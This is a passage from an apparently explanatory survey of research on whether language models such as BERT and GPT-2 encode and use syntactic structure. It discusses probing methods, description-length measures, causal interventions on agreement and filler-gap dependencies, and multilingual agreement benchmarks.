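Vectors computed from a sentence can't hold more information about its parse than the sentence does. If different sentences always get different vectors, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors, so they hold exactly as much. A compressed file of the sentence also holds all of this information, so its presence in the vectors doesn't show that the model has learned syntax.

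Pimentel and colleagues assumed that the vectors are unique. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that left-to-right transformers almost surely give different texts different vectors for the last token. They compared the vectors for about 5 billion pairs of texts and found no match. They also recovered 20-token texts exactly from the vectors of a small GPT-2. The proof does not cover BERT, but it would be just as surprising if two of BERT's vectors were identical.

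The theorem holds for networks with random weights as well as trained ones. An untrained transformer's vectors therefore already contain all the information about the parse, and training can only change how hard that information is to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same point about the text itself, which the vectors fully determine but which may take a lot of computation to recover.

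Pimentel and colleagues accept that probes may measure this "ease of extraction", but think the idea needs a proper definition, and their own results illustrate why. They trained large probes on a multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared it with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. BERT did better on parts of speech in only five languages. In the other six, its estimated advantage was negative. In theory the true advantage can't be negative, since a contextual vector also identifies the word, so the probes must have failed to extract some of the information from the limited training data.

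On dependency labels, BERT was ahead in every language, by at most 12% of the labels' entropy. Pimentel and colleagues took this as a sign that BERT encodes little more syntax than a simple baseline, but the percentage understates the gain. In English, the labels have an entropy of 4.48 bits. A probe given fastText vectors, which represent the two words without context, is left with 1.00 bit of uncertainty. With BERT's vectors, 0.45 bits remain, less than half as much.

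The objection defeats the claim that a probe can discover whether parse information is present, because we already know that it is. It does not affect Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis, which is about how the vectors are arranged. A compressed file lacks this arrangement, and an untrained network has much less of it.

### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure how easy it is to extract labels from vectors. In their setup, two people both have the vectors for a set of words, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If the vectors have a clear relation to the labels, the two can learn it from a few examples and use it to shorten the rest of the message.

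In the simpler of their two methods, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block contains 0.1% of the data and needs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both people then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use the probe's predictions to encode the next block. They retrain after each block, with more data each time. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors)

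where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. With 45 tags, a label in the first block costs about 5.5 bits. Later, a label costs 1 bit if the probe gave it a probability of 50%, and about 0.014 bits if the probe gave it 99%. A probe that learns quickly therefore gives a shorter message than one that reaches the same accuracy only after seeing most of the data.

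Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks, using a large network as the probe. In each pair of numbers, the first is for the real tags and the second is for the arbitrary ones.

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy | Description length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

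With context-free vectors, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones, but describing the arbitrary tags took a message 1.7 times as long. The real tags had the shorter description in all ten versions of the probe, while comparing accuracy was misleading in eight. A second method, which also counts the length of the probe's own description, gave similar results. It removes unneeded units during training. With layer 1 vectors, it reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the arbitrary ones.

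The method also separates trained networks from untrained ones, though less sharply for syntax than for meaning. Semantic roles required 381,000 bits with context-free vectors, 365,000 with an ELMo whose weights above the context-free layer were random, and 212,000 with the trained ELMo. For dependency labels, the figures were 175,000, 106,000 and 74,000. So about two-thirds of the saving from context on dependency labels came from mixing the words' vectors at random, without any learning about how words combine.

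Researchers still use description length, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). It is a good answer to the complaint that nobody had defined ease of extraction, and it supports the claim that training makes syntax easier to read. But it measures ease for a particular kind of probe trained in a particular way. Information that is easy for that probe to extract might be hard for the model's own later layers to use, or the reverse.

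### The same map with a parser's objective

A probe's score can depend on how it is trained even when its size stays the same. Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the structural probe's matrix B but replaced its loss with one from an ordinary parser. The structural probe's loss compares every predicted distance with the true one. The parser's loss looks only at total lengths:

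loss = (total length of the true tree's links) − (total length of the minimum spanning tree's links)

Both totals use the current predicted distances. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", suppose the map puts "rust" at 1.2 from "keys" and 1.0 from "cabinet". If the other links are right, the spanning tree wrongly joins "rust" to "cabinet", and the loss is 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2. The loss falls to zero as soon as "keys" is the nearer noun, whether "cabinet" ends up at 3, its true tree distance from "rust", or at 30.

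Maudslay and colleagues tried both losses on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. Each did better on the score closest to its own training objective, as we would expect. When Maudslay and colleagues turned the predicted distances into trees and counted the links between words in those trees, the average difference in correlation almost vanished.

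Maudslay and colleagues argued that researchers should probe with ordinary parsing methods and prefer UUAS, which people understand better. A reviewer objected that a parser's loss builds the tree into the training, so we can no longer ask whether the probe found trees by itself. They replied that the structural probe trains on the same trees, converted into distances.

How we should train and score a probe depends on the claim we are testing. To find out how many links a linear map can recover, we should use the parser's loss, because the structural probe's UUAS underestimates that number. Hewitt and Manning's claim about geometry also covers words that are several links apart, so testing it requires the distance correlation. Both scores depend on the probe's training as well as the vectors, so a difference of a few points between two studies may only reflect how they trained their probes.

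### Sentences of invented words

A probe might also use meaning to predict a parse. In a sentence with "dog", "bone" and "ate", we can guess the subject and object without looking at the grammar. Gulordava and colleagues removed such clues from agreement tests by using nonce sentences, but probing studies had mostly used ordinary text.

Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced many of the content words in a treebank's test sentences with invented ones. They kept the function words and the regular endings, so "The keys to the cabinet rust" would become something like "The sloves to the brank gliff", with the same parse. They trained the structural probe and the version with the parser's loss on normal sentences, then tested both probes on both kinds of sentence. The models were the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

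With the parser's loss, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points, but BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that uses only each word's fixed vector and position. The structural probe did worse. It was scored by distance correlation and compared with a baseline tree built from the most common links for a sentence of that length, whatever its words. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next. BERT's lead was small even on normal sentences, so a high distance correlation is less impressive than it looks.

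Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that these probes use meaning as well as syntax, and that nobody should cite them as proof that BERT encodes syntax. They did not conclude that BERT lacks syntax, since the weakness may lie in the probes, which had never trained on such sentences. Models also split unfamiliar words into pieces, and the probes used the vector of only the first piece, so some of the drop may come from handling strange spellings rather than from the loss of meaning.

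Meaningless sentences made of real words avoid this problem. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) built such sentences in five languages by replacing each content word with one that occurs elsewhere in the same grammatical surroundings. For example, they replaced a verb that has an object with another verb that can take one. Matching the surroundings matters because random replacement often breaks the grammar. Their annotators judged 78% of the new English sentences grammatical, compared with 36% of those made with Gulordava and colleagues' method.

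The probe in this study predicts each word's head and the type of link between them. With multilingual BERT, it found the right head for 74.2% of English words in normal sentences and 3.8 percentage points fewer in the meaningless ones. The drops in the other languages ranged from 3.2 points in Russian to 7.3 in Arabic. The drops were larger for a multilingual left-to-right model, reaching 12.6 points in Arabic. In every case the probe was far more accurate than baselines that used untrained networks or context-free vectors.

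These smaller drops are better evidence about the role of meaning, because the words are familiar and the sentences are mostly grammatical. They suggest that most of a probe's success doesn't depend on plausible combinations of words. But the replacement words still carry information about their usual grammatical surroundings, so the test doesn't show that the probe could succeed without any information about particular words. *Derivational Probing* acknowledges that its results on when BERT forms each link may also reflect clues from meaning.

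### Models that learned from shuffled text

The most direct test of the second premise is to probe a model that had no chance to learn syntax. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained versions of RoBERTa on text in which the words of each sentence were shuffled. In a milder version, some groups of four neighbouring words stayed together. In the most extreme version, they drew words at random according to their frequency, so the words in a sentence were unrelated.

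They then gave all the models normal sentences and trained two probes, one linear and one with hidden layers, to find each word's head in the Penn Treebank. They also ran agreement tests, on which chance accuracy is 50%.

| Training text | Heads, network probe | Heads, linear probe | Agreement, Wikipedia sentences | Agreement, Marvin and Linzen's templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.0% | 66.5% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
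| Shuffled, four-word groups kept | 85.6% | 66.5% | 66.9% | 70.7% |
| Shuffled word by word | 79.4% | 57.2% | 59.0% | 70.7% |
| Random words | 80.1% | 57.3% | 65.4% | 50.1% |

The network probe found 80% of the heads from the vectors of a model that was trained on random words and so cannot have learned English grammar. The probe must have learned to parse from its own training sentences, using the vectors for little more than each word's identity and position. The second premise is therefore false for this kind of probe. Only the seven-point difference between 80% and 87% can be evidence of what RoBERTa learned from real sentences.

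The models differed much more clearly on the agreement tests, except on the nonce sentences, where the normal model scored 69% and the fully shuffled one 68%. These nonce scores varied widely between training runs, however. A model with four-word groups had almost the same probe results as the normal model but scored 24 points lower on the Wikipedia sentences. Sinha and colleagues concluded that probes miss failures of syntax that behavioural tests reveal.

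Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled models had learned something about word order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting the rarer ones into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed in order, and a model can learn from them which positions are next to each other. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance, and the frequency of certain words depends on the length of the sentence.

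To show that this had an effect, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to decide which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 2,000 training examples, it was right 82% of the time with the normal model, 66% with the fully shuffled one, and 50% with a model that received no position information. When they probed for dependency links, the shuffled model came closest to the normal one on links between adjacent words and fell further behind on longer ones.

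Because of the leak, the shuffled models had some information about word order, which explains why they did better than we might expect. The second premise still fails for large probes. Information about which positions are adjacent helps with parsing, but it isn't information about grammar. If a probe can use it to score 80%, the score still comes mostly from the probe.

The structural probe is much harder to satisfy. It scores very low on context-free vectors and on Vigneaux and colleagues' shuffled model, which shows that it can't build a parse from word identities and positions by itself. The second premise therefore holds fairly well for this probe. Part of its success probably depends on meaning, and the amount of parse information in the vectors was never in doubt. The results still support the claim that training on ordinary text arranges BERT's vectors so that a linear map can read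 off an approximate parse tree.

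## Whether the model uses the structure that probes find

The parse tree that a linear map recovers from BERT's vectors may play no part in BERT's predictions. Each layer applies its own weights to the vectors, and its output depends on some directions in the vector space but not others. In a toy example with the vector (3, 4), a probe might use only the first number while the later layers use only the second. The probe could be right every time, yet changing the 3 to −3 would not affect any prediction.

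Causal interventions test whether the model uses this structure. Researchers change the model's internal vectors and observe whether its output changes as predicted. A convincing intervention changes one piece of information in a vector, preserves the rest, and shifts the predictions as the grammar requires. In the chef sentence, an edit that puts "stores" in the subject's place should favour "were", but the same edit should have no effect if both nouns are singular. Preserving the rest is hard because other information may share the same directions. Chen and Chin also intervened when they swapped main verbs, but they measured the effect on a probe's distances, not on the model's predictions.

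### Removing a property

The removals in *Amnesic Probing*, which measured how well BERT predicts words without a given property, work by repeated projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property. Its weights form a direction θ.
2. Subtract from every vector the part that lies along θ, so that h′ = h − (θ · h / ‖θ‖²) θ.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

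Removing the direction θ = (1, 0) from the toy vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). A property with many labels has one direction per label, and each round removes all of these directions.

Removing directions can hurt performance regardless of what information they contain, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows results for the last layer of the smaller BERT, which has 768 directions. The input words were visible, and BERT recovered 94% of them before any directions were removed.

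| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words recovered after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

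Phrase boundaries are a clear example of information that BERT's last layer contains but doesn't use. A probe reads them well from that layer, yet BERT predicts words just as well when they are removed. BERT may use them in earlier layers, since removing them from the middle layers made it slightly worse at filling in a blank.

BERT does use parts of speech to predict words. Removing the 12 tags did far more harm than removing 264 random directions. In the version with blanks, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final", which suggests it had lost the information that a function word belonged there.

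The researchers also concluded that BERT needs dependency labels, but their results don't support this. They removed the labels by removing 738 of the vector's 768 directions, which leaves almost nothing of it, and removing 738 random directions reduced accuracy nearly as much. When the words to be predicted were masked, accuracy was 4.7% after either removal.

To check further for side damage, they gave the correct labels back and retrained the output layer. With the 12 tags, accuracy rose to 97%, above its original level. This suggests that the tag alone is a strong clue to the word, so the recovery is only weak evidence that the removal took out nothing else. With dependency labels, accuracy reached only 74%, so that removal clearly destroyed other information.

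The method also removes only what a linear classifier can find. After the researchers removed the 12 tags from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could still read them almost as well, with a loss of 6 to 13 points. BERT may therefore use the tags even if removing them has little effect on its predictions, because later layers may rebuild the information.

### Removing number from the subject and the verb

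Predicting words takes many kinds of knowledge, so a general loss of accuracy is weak evidence about any one rule. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) instead studied grammatical number through a task that requires it, verb agreement. They used the same repeated projection to remove the distinction between singular and plural from the smaller BERT's vectors, then tested agreement on the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues with the verb blanked out.

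They applied the removal to one layer at a time, at either the subject or the blank. The table shows the drop in agreement accuracy in percentage points. Layer 0 holds the word vectors before the model adds any context.

| Layer | Number removed from the subject | Number removed from the blank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
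| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

A probe can read the subject's number from the subject's vector almost perfectly at every layer. BERT depends on this information up to about layer 6, but removing it at layer 9 or later makes no difference, because the vector at the blank already contains the information needed to fill it. A probe can therefore find information in a word's vector at layers where the model no longer uses it.

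Unintended damage is less of a concern here than with dependency labels. At most 70 directions were removed, and removing the same number of random directions lowered the score by no more than 1 point at any layer above layer 0. Lasri and colleagues also found no effect when they removed the directions that encode number in verbs from the subject, or the directions that encode number in nouns from the blank.

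BERT therefore uses separate encodings of grammatical number for nouns and verbs, which an ordinary probe can easily miss. A single linear classifier trained on both could identify the number of either perfectly. But removing the classifier's directions at the blank hardly affected agreement, so it was identifying the verb's number from directions that BERT doesn't rely on.

One experiment blocked attention between words to test how the subject's number reaches the verb. Stopping the blank in the verb's place from attending to the subject reduced performance by only about 10 points, even when the block covered several layers. Stopping every word from attending to the subject reduced it by up to 40. Most of the information must therefore pass through other words before reaching the verb, which may explain why Clark and colleagues found no single attention head that reliably links subjects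 to verbs.

These effects are large and occur where expected, and they establish that BERT takes the verb's number from the subject's vector. They don't show how BERT identifies the subject when another noun is nearby, which is the step where sentence structure matters.

### Moving a verb into a relative clause

In "The skater that the officers love is happy", a model has to recognise that "is" lies outside the relative clause. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues altered only this information in BERT's representations in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021). If BERT wrongly encodes the verb as inside the clause, it should tend to make the verb agree with "officers" and choose "are".

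They trained eight linear classifiers in succession to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The training sentences included pairs such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so the same words appeared both inside and outside a relative clause. All the verbs were in the past tense, which kept the classifiers from learning differences between singular and plural verb forms.

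The eight classifiers give eight perpendicular directions. Any vector h is the sum of its parts along these directions, h₁ to h₈, and a remainder h₀ that the classifiers don't use. The altered vector is

h′ = h₀ + α (s₁h₁ + … + s₈h₈)

where sᵢ is −1 if that part is on the wrong side of its classifier's boundary and +1 if it isn't. The remainder stays as it was. To encode "inside the clause", the researchers flip every part that points to "outside". They set α to 4, which also makes the signal four times as strong.

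On sentences with an attractor, the smaller BERT originally gave the wrong verb an average of 8% of the combined probability of "is" and "are". Encoding the blank as inside the clause raised this share by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Encoding it as outside lowered the share by up to 2 points, but there was little room to improve. On the sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, encoding the blank as outside lowered the share by up to 16 points.

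The pattern of effects is better evidence than their size. The error changed little when both nouns had the same number or when there was no relative clause, as the grammar predicts. Edits along random directions had very small effects with no clear pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT's representation of these clauses is partly shared across types.

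Probes could read the clause boundary from every layer, but altering it had the predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8. Even in those layers, BERT usually predicted the right verb after the edit. It may have used other information to identify the subject, or the eight directions may have captured only part of what it uses. Some vectors altered at fourfold strength may also be unlike any that BERT normally produces, although Ravfogel and colleagues found similar trends with other values of α.

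### Changing the tree that a probe decodes

A clause boundary is only one part of a parse. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested whether BERT uses the tree distances that Hewitt and Manning's structural probe reads. They chose sentences with two possible parses:

- The woman saw the boy and the dog **[was / were]** falling.
- When the dog scratched the vet **[she / immediately]** ran.

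In the first sentence, "were" fits if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" fits if "the dog" begins a new clause. In the second, "she" fits if the dog scratched the vet, and "immediately" fits if the vet ran. BERT's input has a blank in place of the words in bold.

The researchers froze the trained probe and adjusted the sentence's vectors in small steps until the probe's distances matched one of the two parses. They then passed the new vectors to the remaining layers of the larger BERT and read its predictions for the blank.

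The predictions changed in the direction expected from the grammar. For sentences like the first, edits toward the parse with two falling creatures, at any layer from 4 to 21, made plural verbs more probable than edits toward the other parse did. For sentences like the second, edits toward the parse in which the vet ran favoured adverbs at layers 5 to 19. These results come from a three-layer probe. Linear distance probes had weaker effects in the same direction, so BERT's use of tree distance may not be fully linear.

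Comparing the two parses is a good control for side effects, because both edits disturb the vectors and lead to a valid reading, and only the direction of the change differs. Still, the method can alter anything that lowers the probe's error. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that matching number helps bring a subject and verb together in the probe's space, so an edit meant to change the tree might also have made the blank more plural. That can't explain the results for the second kind of sentence, where the choice doesn't depend on number.

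Two other results were negative. The depth probe was accurate on treebank sentences, but edits based on it had no consistent effect on the predictions. Tucker and colleagues also tested a BERT model further trained to answer questions, using items such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" The edits produced the intended trees, but the answers didn't change accordingly. BERT's use of tree distance may therefore depend on the task. Their study is the best direct evidence that BERT uses such distances at all.

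### Do models with better trees have better grammar?

If models rely on the trees that probes decode, we might expect a model with more accurate trees to do better on grammar tests. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, including some from the GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and T5 families. They trained three probes on each model: the structural probe, Limisiewicz and Mareček's orthogonal version, and a probe that picks each word's head. They applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP's minimal pairs and compared the probes' scores with each model's accuracy on the pairs.

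The table shows how well each probe's score predicts BLiMP accuracy across the models. A slope of 0.133 means that if one model's trees contain 10 percentage points more of the true links than another's, it should score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The p-value is the chance of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no relation. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the probe's score explains, with a correction that can make it slightly negative.

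| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head of each word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

None of the three is a statistically significant predictor of accuracy. Subject-verb agreement, where a parse should be most useful, showed no relation either, and the structural probe's slope there was slightly negative (−0.108).

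Agarwal and colleagues also trained a non-syntactic control probe, which predicts the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. A model with better vectors in general might do well on probes as well as grammar tests, and the control helps separate this effect from syntax. When they added the control to the analysis, the structural probe's slope fell to 0.109.

Tree scores predicted accuracy in only one category, the agreement of words like "themselves" and "herself", with adjusted R² of 0.27 for the structural probe and 0.36 for the orthogonal one. This held with the control included. But the control probe by itself predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, which there was no reason to expect, so a single correlation among many categories may well be chance.

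A whole tree contains many links that are irrelevant to a given sentence pair. A narrower test used the two hardest paradigms for subject-verb agreement and the two hardest for filler-gap dependencies, which connect a word like "who" to the empty position where it belongs. For each sentence, the test checked whether the structural probe found the critical link, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model got the pair right. In three of the four paradigms, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

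The match rate is about what we would see if the probe's success and the model's were unrelated. For example, if a probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and the model gets 70% of the pairs right, independent outcomes match 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the time. A comparison within each model gave a similar result. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms had at least five models with significantly better trees on the pairs they got right.

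The study is strong evidence against using UUAS to judge how much grammar a model has. It is much weaker evidence that models don't use tree structure, for several reasons:

- **A missing correlation between models leaves open use within each one.** All 32 might rely on tree distance and have enough of it to solve the pairs. Differences in UUAS would then reflect how neatly each model's vectors fit a linear map, not how well it parses.
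- **The probe may miss structure that the model has.** As with verbs after a prepositional phrase, a failed link in the decoded tree doesn't mean that the model failed to find the subject.
- **BLiMP doesn't always require a tree.** The simple rules of Vázquez Martínez and colleagues solved 84% of it.
- **Thirty-two models are not many.** The reported figures are compatible with any slope from about −0.04 to 0.30, and the upper end would be a useful relation. The sample also mixes models that read left to right with models that see the whole sentence, which need different scoring methods.

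The researchers point out that they did no interventions. They compared models with each other, while Tucker and colleagues changed the vectors inside a single model, so both results can be true.

### Neurons that carry agreement

Researchers can also look for the parts of a network that a grammatical choice depends on, without starting from a probe. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) does this for single neurons, each of which holds one number in a layer's output. It tests five sizes of GPT-2 and two other early transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet.

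They first measured how strongly the whole model responds to the subject. Let r be the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. For a sentence with a singular subject and the same sentence with a plural one,

total effect = 1 / (r_singular × r_plural) − 1

If the right form is 50 times as probable as the wrong one in both sentences, the total effect is 50 × 50 − 1 = 2,499. In GPT-2, the effect was between 1,000 and 5,000 when the subject was next to the verb, and it was close to zero in models with random weights. Adverbs between the subject and verb raised the effect, perhaps because they signal that a verb is coming, while attractors lowered it. Larger models didn't have consistently larger effects, even though they predict the right form more often.

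To measure how much of this effect passes through a given neuron, the researchers kept the sentence unchanged and set the neuron to the value it would have had if the subject had the opposite number. If "laugh" then becomes more probable after "The author", the neuron carries some information about the subject's number. Because the neuron takes the inserted value in a normal sentence, this change is less disruptive than removal or a fourfold exaggeration.

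GPT-2 and Transformer-XL had two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. XLNet, which was trained on text in many word orders, had one mechanism for all constructions. Tree distance alone doesn't easily explain the result for GPT-2, because the subject is equally close to the verb in the tree whether or not other words separate them. But agreement did depend on similar neurons in sentences with similar structures, so the mechanism isn't just a list of word pairs. The method gave no consistent results for attention heads.

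### Units shared between kinds of agreement

English also has agreement between other words, as in "these keys" and "the girls hurt themselves". Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, asked whether models use the same units for different types of agreement. They studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Mistral. For each of BLiMP's 67 paradigms, they found the 1% of units (again single numbers in the layers' outputs) whose activity differed most between the good and bad sentences.

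The units were consistent. When the researchers split a paradigm into two halves, the sets found from each half shared 63% to 95% of their units. When they randomly labelled grammatical sentences "good" or "bad", the overlap was about 1%.

They then set the selected units to zero and retested the model on pairs they had not used to find those units. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, next to the loss from disabling the same number of random units.

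| Intervention | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| Set 0.5% of units to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Set 1% of units to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Set 5% of units to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| Set 1% of units to an average value | 7.9 | 5.8 |

Zeroing a small set of the selected units does much more harm than zeroing random ones. With 5% of units, however, most of the loss is general damage, and replacing 1% with an average value leaves a gap of only about two points between selected and random units. These results are averages, and the models differ widely. When 1% of units were zeroed, Gemma lost 20.9 points and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model lost only 0.8. The selected units therefore play some part in the models' judgments, but how large a part depends heavily on the model and the method.

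Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the sets of units and found that paradigms for different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units on average, while agreement paradigms shared 6% to 8% with paradigms for other phenomena. No unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 paradigms, which is evidence against a general-purpose syntax module.

The overlap may be partly a response to odd sentences of any kind. When the researchers replaced a noun or verb with an unsuitable one but kept the grammar intact, the units that responded had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, not far below the overlap between different kinds of agreement. They also measured activity at the end of each sentence, so some units may respond to an error after it has occurred and play no part in choosing the verb. Finally, they tested the effect of disabling each set of units only on its own paradigm.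 A stronger test of sharing would check whether disabling the units for "these keys" makes the model worse at "the keys are".

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that test. It compares twelve tasks in the smallest version of GPT-2, looking at larger parts of the network (attention heads and the weight matrices between them). The three tasks that involved subject-verb agreement relied on similar parts. When the researchers kept only the portion of the model's vectors associated with two of these parts, the preference for the right verb rose in all three tasks, by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 2.2. But the preference for the expected answer also rose in two tasks about gender, by factors of about 9 and 2.6. The two parts may therefore carry features of the subject more generally, such as number and gender, instead of a rule for verbs.

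Kryvosheieva and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Javier Ferrando and Marta Costa-jussà as evidence that models can use the same mechanism for subject-verb agreement in more than one language.

### Beyond agreement

Filler-gap dependencies are a harder test of structure because they depend on a position with no word in it. "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete, while "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) ran a model on both versions, copied the output of one component from the first run into the second, and measured how much the prediction changed. This method, called activation patching, needs no trained probe.

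In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same few attention heads in the middle layers mattered in all seven filler-gap constructions tested, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the man that the boss scared". These heads carry information from the filler to the verb, where the model predicts whether an object should follow. A control task, matching capital cities to countries, showed a different pattern. Strengthening the components also improved the model's accuracy on tests of grammaticality, which is good evidence that the model uses them in sentences other than those used to find them.

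Words like "any" and "ever" had no such shared mechanism. The components that mattered differed between sentences with "no", "if" and superlatives, perhaps because words like "any" depend on meaning as well as structure.

Kumon and Yanaka also used a method that learns from examples which directions to swap. Its results changed considerably on sentences with new vocabulary, while patching results stayed about the same. A trained intervention, like a probe, can therefore pick up patterns specific to its training set.

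## Whether grammatical structure is shared across languages

Most experiments on syntax in language models use English, where a model that relies on word position can easily appear to use grammatical structure. English verbs have few forms, and the subject nearly always comes before the verb, so a rule like "agree with the first noun" often gives the right answer. The rule fails in the German sentence "Diese Romane empfahl der Autor" ("The author recommended these novels"), which puts the object first. The verb is singular to agree with "der Autor", which the form of "der" marks as the subject.

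*Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests* (Zaczynska, Feldhus and colleagues, 2020) tested two German versions of BERT on such sentences. One was right 80% of the time and the other 73%, while both scored at least 94% on simple sentences. Accuracy was lower when the two nouns differed in number, so the models seem to rely partly on position.

A model that handles many languages might have one grammar for all of them or separate rules for each, and studying English alone can't show which.

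### Agreement in five languages

Gulordava and colleagues tested agreement in four languages with sentences from treebanks. In *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020) instead created CLAMS by translating seven of Marvin and Linzen's English constructions into French, German, Hebrew and Russian, which allows direct comparison across languages. For each of these languages and English, they trained an LSTM on about 80 million words of Wikipedia, and they trained another on all five languages together. They also tested multilingual BERT, which was trained on text in 104 languages.

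| Language | LSTM, one language | LSTM, five languages | Multilingual BERT, simple sentences | Multilingual BERT, after a prepositional phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 74% | 100% | 92% |
| French | 83% | 78% | 100% | 57% |
| German | 90% | 81% | 95% | 95% |
| Hebrew | 88% | 81% | 70% | 62% |
| Russian | 85% | 76% | 65% | 56% |

The LSTM scores are averages over all seven constructions. The five-language LSTM did worse than the single-language LSTMs in every language, even though it had five times as much text. It should have done better if it could reuse what it learned about relative clauses in one language for another. Mueller and colleagues concluded that the languages interfered with each other. But they used the same network size and settings for both kinds of LSTM, so the shared one may have been too small for five languages.

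Multilingual BERT did poorly in Hebrew and Russian even when the verb was next to its subject, so sentence structure probably isn't its main difficulty in those languages. Mueller and colleagues suspected that the problem was its vocabulary. All 104 languages share 110,000 entries, and most of the training text is probably in Latin script. On a wider set of English agreement tests, the model averaged 87%, close to the 89% of English-only BERT. It lost the most accuracy on relative clauses without "that".

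They also expected rich inflection to help, because word endings give extra clues to structure. The single-language LSTMs did tend to score higher in languages with more inflection. German was the exception, with the highest score but less inflection than Hebrew or Russian. Multilingual BERT tended to score lower in languages with more inflection. Five languages are too few to establish whether inflection helps.

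### Agreement in a hundred languages

Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, produced 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages. Templates for so many languages would require experts in each one, so they generated the pairs automatically from Universal Dependencies treebanks and UniMorph, a collection of tables that list the forms of each word. The procedure has four steps:

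1. Search the treebanks for verbs whose subject is a noun.
2. Check that the language requires the two to agree.
3. Look up a form of the verb with a different number, person or gender, and swap it in.
4. Keep at most 100 pairs for each kind of agreement, with a balanced mix of words, distances and attractors.

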